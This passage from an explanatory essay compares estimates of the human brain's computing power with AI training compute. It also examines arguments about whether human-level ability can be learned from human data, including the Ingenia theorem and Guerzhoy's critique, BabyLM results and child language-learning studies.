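For the second number, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16. Direct recordings may suggest higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

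The third number is the hardest to settle. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper value is 100 FLOP. This covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, with some room left for processes that nobody yet understands.

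The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Better microscopes and recordings could narrow the ranges of the first two numbers. The third number accounts for a factor of 100 in the spread, and neuroscientists can't determine it by counting because it depends on how much of the activity at a synapse matters to thinking.

Simulating when a neuron fires also takes arithmetic, and the amount depends on the model. A simple model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses differential equations to follow the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, takes about 10⁶ per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Both totals fit within the range above. However, a program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a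 spike had arrived, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second before doing any further arithmetic.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

### Why earlier estimates differ

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand the retina's task unusually well (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998). By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied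 by that ratio to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier reached 10¹³ from the same 10⁹ by comparing numbers of neurons. Using neuron count instead of size thus changes the answer tenfold. Both calculations also assume that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does, and that a vision program that finds edges and motion reproduces most of what the retina does.

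In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated as close to an upper limit, with Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower figure. At one signal per second instead of 100, the product would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Much of the gap between Bostrom's figure and the lower ones therefore comes from a firing rate that Lennie's energy calculation makes very hard to believe.

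In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that doing what the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that reproducing a particular person's brain would take 10¹⁹. He chose the first figure to be cautious, since he had got lower estimates by scaling up simulations of small brain regions: 10¹⁴ from work on locating sounds and 10¹⁵ from work on the cerebellum. He reached the 10¹⁹ figure by allowing 1,000 calculations for each of about 10¹⁶ synaptic events, to capture interactions inside the cell.

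| Estimate | How the author reached it | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapse count at 100 signals per second | 10¹⁷, as an upper figure |
| Kurzweil, 2005, same function | Simulated brain regions, scaled up and rounded upwards | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, copy of a person | 1,000 calculations per synaptic event | 10¹⁹ |
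| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapse count at 0.1 to 1 spike per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

These estimates are expressed in instructions, calculations, operations or FLOP, which are not quite the same unit. Their rough agreement is also weaker support than it looks. Carlsmith points out that estimates based on synapses share one basic approach, so if that approach is wrong, all of them are poor guides. Estimates that assume finer detail matters are far larger. Henry Markram, of the Blue Brain Project, said in 2018 that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

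### How complex is one neuron?

The simple count treats a neuron as a device that adds its inputs, and the artificial units in today's neural networks do little more than that. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, long branches on which signals can amplify or block one another before they reach the cell body.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much this adds. They fed random patterns of input spikes to an existing computer model of a rat cortical neuron, which tracks the voltages throughout the neuron's branches. They then trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when the modelled cell would fire in response to the same inputs.

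They first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. For the detailed rat cell, the smallest network that fit well had seven layers of 128 channels (parallel sets of units) each. The researchers traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses whose effect grows with the voltage around them, so that neighbouring inputs strengthen one another. Without these receptors, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell.

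Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons required that much, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range. He called the result suggestive but did not raise his estimate to match, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough.

In July 2026 the same group published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the journal *PNAS*. They modelled 24 cortical cells, 12 from each species, and trained networks of a fixed size to imitate them. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for the study, define a "functional complexity index" as follows:

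FCI = log₁₀[1000 × (1 − AUC)] / log₁₀[1000 × (1 − 0.9)]

AUC measures how well the network predicts spikes. It is the probability that the network gives a higher spike likelihood to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Perfect prediction gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The index rises from 0 to 1 as AUC falls from 0.999 to 0.9, so a higher index means that the network imitates the cell less accurately.

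The mean index was 0.3803 for the human cells and 0.2244 for the rat cells, and every human cell scored higher than every rat cell. These means correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network imitated both kinds of cell very well, ranking about 0.6% of pairs wrongly for a typical human cell and about 0.3% for a typical rat cell.

The networks had only three layers, but each may need slightly more computation to imitate a neuron than the seven-layer network from 2020. The released files are 59 megabytes each at four bytes per weight, so each network has about 15 million weights. If a network uses each weight once per simulated millisecond, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

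According to The Brighter Side of News' *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought*, the total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index among 58 shape features. Based on earlier evidence, the researchers assumed stronger NMDA effects in the human cells than in the rat cells, so part of the measured difference depends on how accurate that assumption is. They left out active electrical processes in human dendrites because too few measurements exist to model them, and including these might widen the gap.

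### Hard to imitate, or good at computing?

Idan Segev, who co-led the study, called a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the work may inspire AI with more powerful artificial units. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* had already linked the group's earlier result to machines' lower computational power. These claims all assume that a neuron that is hard to imitate does a lot of useful computing.

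The computing power needed to predict a system is a poor measure of the system's own computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict but which cannot do what a supercomputer does. Turing's small program at Manchester was also very hard to predict, though it did very little computing. The ability to imitate another system is a poor measure too. A person cannot keep up with a pocket calculator on long multiplications, but this does not show that the calculator has more computing power than the person's brain.

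A perfect imitation of a neuron has to reproduce every detail of its behaviour, including details that make no difference to the rest of the brain. Similarly, a machine that had to predict the exact shape of every handwritten letter would need far more computation than one that only had to read the words. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters in most of the brain, or only their average rate. If only the average rate matters, much of the computation in networks that predict spikes to the millisecond is unnecessary.

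The index also depends on the type of network used to imitate the cell. But the ranking of the cells stayed much the same with other network depths, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by the same group, reports that a human cell was harder to imitate than a rat cell at every depth. The difference between the species is therefore probably not due to one network design. A different measure in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* uses no artificial network. It counts how many local electrical surges a cell's dendrites can produce at once without the surges disturbing one another. This comes closer to measuring what the cell itself can do, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity a working brain uses.

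There is also an argument that dendrites add little computation. If a simple neuron adds 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and passes the total through a function that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendrites, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the total is 10 × 110 + 20 = 1,120 FLOP, about 11% more. Since dendrites form a tree, the number of such branches cannot exceed the number of inputs, so on these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold. Dendrites add more if the program would otherwise compute only when a spike arrives, because it would then have to keep updating the branches between spikes.

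Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to train a real cortical neuron to do something useful, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would show that the cell can use its complexity, which imitating the cell cannot show. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

### What 20 watts can tell

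A physical limit provides a check on the largest figures. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Anders Sandberg's 2016 calculation, which Carlsmith cites, gave about 2 × 10²² because it used a value less than half as large for the energy per operation.) If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a machine needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to do as much computing as the brain.

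The single-neuron figure of 2 × 10²¹ would put the brain within a factor of about four of this limit. Yet Carlsmith quotes an estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for each bit. Neurons therefore probably carry out far fewer operations than the networks that imitate them. Carlsmith finds the argument from energy persuasive, though not conclusive, so he doubts that doing the brain's work requires more computing power than the limit allows.

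Claims that brains are far more efficient than computers also use the 20-watt figure for the brain's power use. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and up to 700 watts. If the brain also does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it would be 3,500 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip would be about three times as efficient as the brain. The power figures are fairly reliable, but the brain's efficiency per operation is no more certain than the estimate of how many operations it does per second.

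The difference in power consumption may not matter much for knowledge work. A 700-watt chip running for 2,000 working hours uses 1,400 kilowatt-hours, which costs very little compared with a professional's salary. Large models run on many chips, but they also serve many users at once.

### A lifetime of computation

A comparison of speeds covers only the running of a finished system, and training takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

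His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around training in 2020, using several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce human-level ability. The simplest is the lifetime anchor. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers have since gone well beyond this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. Whether the models have passed a human lifetime, and by how much, depends on the brain's assumed speed:

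| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 × 10²¹ (from the single-neuron study) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.00025 |

If the middle estimate is right, a shortage of training computation cannot explain why GPT-4 fell so far short of people by the measure in *A Definition of AGI*. With the methods its developers used, 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough for human-level AI, so anyone who expected it as soon as training runs reached that number was wrong, unless the brain's real figure is much higher.

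More computation still appears useful, since models have continued to improve as developers have used more of it in training. But passing the lifetime anchor doesn't show that a model has learned as much as a person, because the model learns by another method from different material. How much data each kind of learner needs is a separate question. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so Cotra included an evolution anchor, which counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the child's ancestors and comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Grok 4 used less than a trillionth of that. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight in her forecast and relied mostly on estimates of how much computation it would take to train a network roughly as large as the brain.

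The lifetime comparison looks quite different when it is made in energy. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years. A training run of GPT-4's size on H100 chips would use at least 3,900 megawatt-hours, more than 700 times as much, even if every chip worked at its full rated speed. But a company can copy a network after training it, whereas every new lawyer has to go through the 30 years herself.

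### Bounds and forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected all forecasts of this kind in 2021. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one uses doesn't indicate how much the other needs. As an analogy, he said that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

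Computing power is more closely connected to intelligence than electricity is, since every AI program must compute something. But the history of these forecasts supports Yudkowsky's main point. Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a single chip at about that price could perform 10¹⁴. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and the Japanese machine Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Their hardware predictions were good, but the machines still could not do what a brain does because nobody had the software, a difficulty both men had recognised.

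In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell challenged a different assumption, that intelligence is all in the brain. She listed it among the fallacies that make AI look easier than it is, and argued that human thinking depends on the body, emotion and social life. If she is right, an estimate of the brain's computing power leaves out part of what makes people capable. Carlsmith grants that many tasks need more than a brain, and estimates only the brain's share. This is a reasonable answer for a finished system that reads and writes documents. It is less convincing for the lifetime anchor, because a child learns by handling things and dealing with people, which a count of FLOP doesn't include.

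Carlsmith defends his figures as rough bounds, not as the brain's true equivalent in FLOP/s. He imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only an old steel one to study. She might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do what the steel does, but a better design might need far fewer, and she still would not know how to build one. His estimates also assume that the computer has all the memory it needs and can move data quickly enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

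Estimates of the brain's computing power help rebut the claim that no affordable computer could ever have enough raw power, since by most of them a few chips already do. But they don't show when human-level AI will arrive. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating them would take less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, even with the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every cell, which is a tiny fraction of what one modern chip can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

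## Can human ability be learned from human data?

The universal approximation theorem does not show whether training can find weights good enough for human-level work with the data and computing time that developers can obtain. One group of critics claims to have proved that training can't do this. Others find that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language an LLM receives.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

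Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, but deny that engineers can therefore build a human-like mind in practice. To show this, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that exists now or ever will. Each of her examples pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

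They call her task AI-by-Learning. She receives a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D. She has to find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D covers human situations and behaviours. It determines how often each situation arises and what people do in it.
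- s is a situation drawn at random from D and written as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how much detail a situation can contain.
- B is the set of all behaviours the algorithm could produce, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. |B| and |B_s| are the numbers of behaviours in these sets.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s. The left side of the formula is therefore the probability that it does something human-like.
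- |B_s|/|B| is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat it.
- δ(n) is the probability that the learning method finds such an algorithm at all.

Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", which means that for some constant d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. This requirement is very weak. Suppose two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, so that guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If n = 100 and d = 3, ε(n) and δ(n) can each be as small as one in a million. An algorithm would then pass if it behaved like a person 25.0001% of the time, and the method would only have to find such an algorithm in one of every million attempts.

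The researchers claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows impractically fast as n increases. A method that takes n³ steps needs 1,000 steps when n is 10 and a million when n is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024 steps when n is 10 but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when n is 100, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

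Dr Ingenia is allowed to assume that the finished algorithm runs quickly in every situation. The difficulty is therefore in finding the algorithm, and it would remain even if thinking itself took very little computation.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve another problem that someone has already proved hard. This kind of argument is called a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives a number k and can draw examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a label y that is either 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that one of two things is true:

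1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts the label with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = ½ and n = 10,000, the extra term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so in the second case no short program beats a coin toss by a detectable amount. The solver only has to say which case holds, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. A solver who tried every 1,000-bit program would have to test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, which gives some sense of the difficulty.

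Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each string x as a situation and its label y as the behaviour, sets K equal to k, and runs her method on the examples.
2. She tests the resulting algorithm on fresh examples and counts how many labels it gets right.
3. She repeats both steps many times and keeps the best algorithm.
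4. She answers "perfect" if this algorithm does clearly better than 50%, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, her method must find an algorithm that beats chance in a non-negligible share of its runs. If that share were 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If no good program exists, nothing her method finds can score noticeably above 50%. So her answer is almost always right, and the procedure takes polynomial time. But Hirahara proved that no such procedure exists, so her fast method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. Like most such results, it depends on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists believe, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

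### Decoys and makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They mean a system that can pass for a mind, or for some part of one such as language or reasoning, but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not think engineers can avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because quickly building the pieces and quickly putting them together would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

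Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly worried about psychology, where some researchers now treat LLMs as models of human thought or use them in place of human volunteers in experiments. They trace this to "makeism", their name for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that nobody can explain a mind without building one. Both versions assume that people can build a mind, which the theorem is meant to refute. Van Rooij and colleagues think computer science should instead help psychologists state theories exactly and check whether any brain could carry out what those theories require.

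Someone can reject makeism without the theorem, because a system that gives the same answers as people may reach them by a different method. The theorem matters more for forecasts. If it is right, learning from human data will not yield AI that even roughly matches human behaviour, however much data and hardware companies buy.

The researchers say that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe given how they define that standard. Almost every possible string of characters would be a nonsensical reply to an email, so random guessing would hardly ever produce an acceptable answer, whereas a chatbot often does. They could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become increasingly complex, but then performance on situations of any particular size could not show that a system had failed or succeeded. They also say that anyone who finds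 an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Strict testing is good advice, but as a general rule their claim would let them dismiss any favourable result.

### One letter for two distributions

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a more basic fault. Guerzhoy begins by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels that name what they show. If the photographs replace situations and the labels replace behaviours, every step of the proof still follows. The conclusion is then that no computer can feasibly learn to label ImageNet, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

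The theorem allows for success when n is small, but n is large for ImageNet. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, takes up about 1.2 million bits. Guerzhoy also gives the example of a learner that has to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, so a small n can't explain the success, but the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

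The proof is flawed because it uses D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, her method has to work on any distribution that an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and they assume in the appendix that it learns "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on a distribution that has nothing to do with people. Such a method would not contradict Hirahara's result, so the proof does not rule it out.

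Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about a well-known logic puzzle, in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. The general problem is hard in the same sense as AI-by-Learning. But if each condition involves at most two variables, a simple method solves the puzzle quickly. The hardness of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

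The proof does show that, under the usual assumptions, every fast learning method fails on some distributions. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. Guerzhoy adds that the theorem does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, although van Rooij and colleagues say it does. They gave Dr Ingenia perfect data, which makes her job easier, but they also required her method to work on arbitrary distributions, which may make the job much harder.

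According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij answers that the proof uses only distributions from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too little. It allows distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce, and ones in which a cryptographic function scrambles each situation to produce the "behaviour". The researchers still relied on the 2024 proof when they restated their conclusion in 2026. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the proof, has since also published Guerzhoy's objection.

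### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then have to show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules, which eliminates most of the moves a learner might otherwise have to consider.

With pen and paper, people can follow almost any set of instructions, including instructions for functions that are very hard to learn from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy gives reasons to doubt that this makes human behaviour hard to learn. The task may become much easier if the data include the working on paper, and without the working it may be a task that nobody should expect a learner to manage. For example, if a person encrypts messages with a secret random key used only once, no learner can predict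 the resulting text without the key. Another person couldn't predict it either, and no employer would ask for it. Guerzhoy also points out that when people carry out a complicated procedure, code for it probably exists already, and a model might learn from that code.

Inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some answers to others that fit its data equally well, is a further obstacle to any repair. Every learner needs one. Suppose a learner has to label strings of 20 bits with 0 or 1, and has seen the labels of 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Every possible labelling of the remaining 1,047,576 is consistent with what it has seen, and for any given new string, exactly half of these labellings assign it a 1. If they are all equally likely, the examples don't help the learner label new strings. Learning works only when the rules that hold in the world tend to be the ones the learner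 prefers.

The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a useful bias of this kind. It applied the same small detectors to every part of an image, so what it learned about an ear in the top left corner carried over to ears elsewhere. Guerzhoy argues that proving a general search hopeless does not show that a learner with the right preferences would fail. He does not say that the original proof fails because it ignores inductive bias. He accepts that nobody knows which preferences would be enough for human-level AI, and that nobody may ever find them.

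*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from the existence of people. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use human language. If producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something fantastically unlikely happened. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt the assumption. However, both conclusions can be avoided, because intractability describes how fast a difficulty grows, which doesn't determine how hard a single case is. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it had to succeed only once, with organisms of one particular complexity.

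A similar argument about children avoids this gap. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, so a child's brain must be running some learning method. That method produces human behaviour from a few years of experience, without astronomical resources. Dr Ingenia may use any method, including this one, so at least one feasible method exists for actual human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a newborn's brain already contains much of the solution, and that finding it again would be the hard part. That may be true, but it is a claim about biology and engineering that their theorem does not support.

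One of their conclusions doesn't depend on the theorem. No company has shown that more data and larger networks will inevitably produce human-level AI, and anyone who claims they will should give an argument for it. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof.

Even if the reduction were sound, the theorem would also have little bearing on paid work. Dr Ingenia aims to reproduce human behaviour, while an employer wants good work, which may be quite unlike what a person would produce. She also learns only from examples she is given, whereas developers let models attempt tasks and then score the results. This kind of exchange can change how hard a problem is. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner who may ask questions can efficiently work out the rules of any finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Researchers later found that, under standard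 cryptographic assumptions, random examples alone are not enough to do this efficiently.

### The words a child hears and the text a model reads

The amount a learner gets out of each example is its sample efficiency. By this measure children are far ahead of LLMs. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, the ratio is

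(36 × 10¹² × 0.75) / 10⁸ = 270,000

The leading American companies no longer say how much text they use, but figures for some earlier models show how the gap has grown.

| Learner | Words of training | Multiple of a 13-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | about 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | about 11 trillion | about 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | about 27 trillion | 270,000 |

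For knowledge work, an adult professional is a somewhat better comparison than a child. A lawyer who reads for four hours on each of 250 working days a year, at 250 words a minute, reads 15 million words a year, or 300 million in 20 years. The 100 million words from childhood bring the total to 400 million, and Qwen3's training text is still almost 70,000 times as long. But that text covers more than a hundred languages and most academic subjects, which is more than any lawyer knows. The ratio therefore overstates how much more text the model needs than a person does to learn any one thing.

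A model that only stored word sequences would need even more text. Older language models, called n-gram models, counted how often each word had followed the few words before it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and 27 trillion words of text can contain at most one in 3.7 million of them. An n-gram model has no useful data on a sequence it has never counted. Guerzhoy suspects that some of the pessimism about LLMs, including van Rooij's, comes from an analogy with n-gram models.

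Neural language models can learn to handle word sequences that are absent from their training text. The blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a grammatical construction from the training text: the unusual use of "a" with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". Their models, trained on about 100 million words, still learned much about the construction from related phrases such as "a few days". When the training text did include the construction, models learned it better if a greater variety of words filled its slots, which suggests that variety in the data can matter as well as quantity.

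### Models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests directly whether neural networks need so much text. Entrants in its main track may train on at most 100 million words, and a harder track allows only 10 million. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Many of the test questions concern grammar. The network receives two sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Other tests require it to answer questions about short passages or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

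In the first year, the organisers reported that the winning models did better on these tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The winning teams had changed the network and the training method. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, but this helped little. In the second year, the best entry was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entrants could also train on pictures with captions, but nobody beat the organisers' own baseline models in that track. Scores rose with the amount of computation, partly because teams could train on the same words many times.

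Repetition complicates the comparison with children, who rarely hear the same 100 million words a hundred times. The organisers therefore limited entrants to ten passes through the text in the 2025 round. They also added a track in which a small model learns from a larger one's feedback, somewhat as a child learns from an adult. They again found that new network designs and training goals tended to do best.

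These results undermine the claim that neural networks need more text than any human encounters to learn grammar. They don't show that a network could become a competent lawyer with as little text as a person encounters, because the tests contain no professional work. Much of the big models' usefulness comes from facts and patterns of argument that a collection of film subtitles and children's stories doesn't contain.

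In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University came closer to a child's real experience. They used recordings from a lightweight camera that one child in Australia wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, and some 37,500 utterances from the people around him, which were transcribed. One network turned video frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for the utterances. Training moved a frame's list and an utterance's list closer together when the two came from the same moment, and further apart when they didn't.

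The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four pictures taken from the child's own recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with captions, scored 67% on the same test. But the small model scored only 35% with unfamiliar pictures of objects on a plain background.

The model had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so the study counts against the view that a child must be born with special knowledge to start naming things. But the child's behavior helped the model learn, because the camera pointed where he turned his head and his parents tended to talk about what was in front of him. The model also worked from written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. And it learned to match words with pictures, which is much simpler than following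 a conversation.

### What a newborn brings, and what the senses add

One explanation of the gap is that evolution gave the child's brain a head start, so an LLM's training may correspond to evolution and childhood together. On this view, comparing the LLM's training text with a single childhood leaves out evolution, which is most of the human side of the comparison.

This is partly true, but the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying 2 bits, or about 780 megabytes in total. If the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, that is at most about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, even if the whole genome did nothing else. Genes therefore cannot set each connection as training sets each weight. They can pass on a plan for growing a brain and rules by which it learns, which together amount to an inductive bias, but not knowledge of subjects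 such as contract law.

A researcher who studies human vision makes a similar distinction in a comment on *What cognitive science can learn from AI*. He thinks networks need huge amounts of data because they lack people's inborn biases, and that ordinary training is a poor substitute for evolution. If he is right, engineers could close much of the gap by building better biases into networks. BabyLM's winners took some steps in that direction. But if nobody finds those biases, developers will have to keep making up for their absence with data.

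Another reply is that children receive far more than words. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. This gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated that a child takes in about 50 times as much raw data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. At his rate of 2 bytes per token, the child's data is still 16 times Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. He argued from this comparison that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI. The comparison can equally be used to defend LLMs, because it suggests that they learn from less raw data than a child does.

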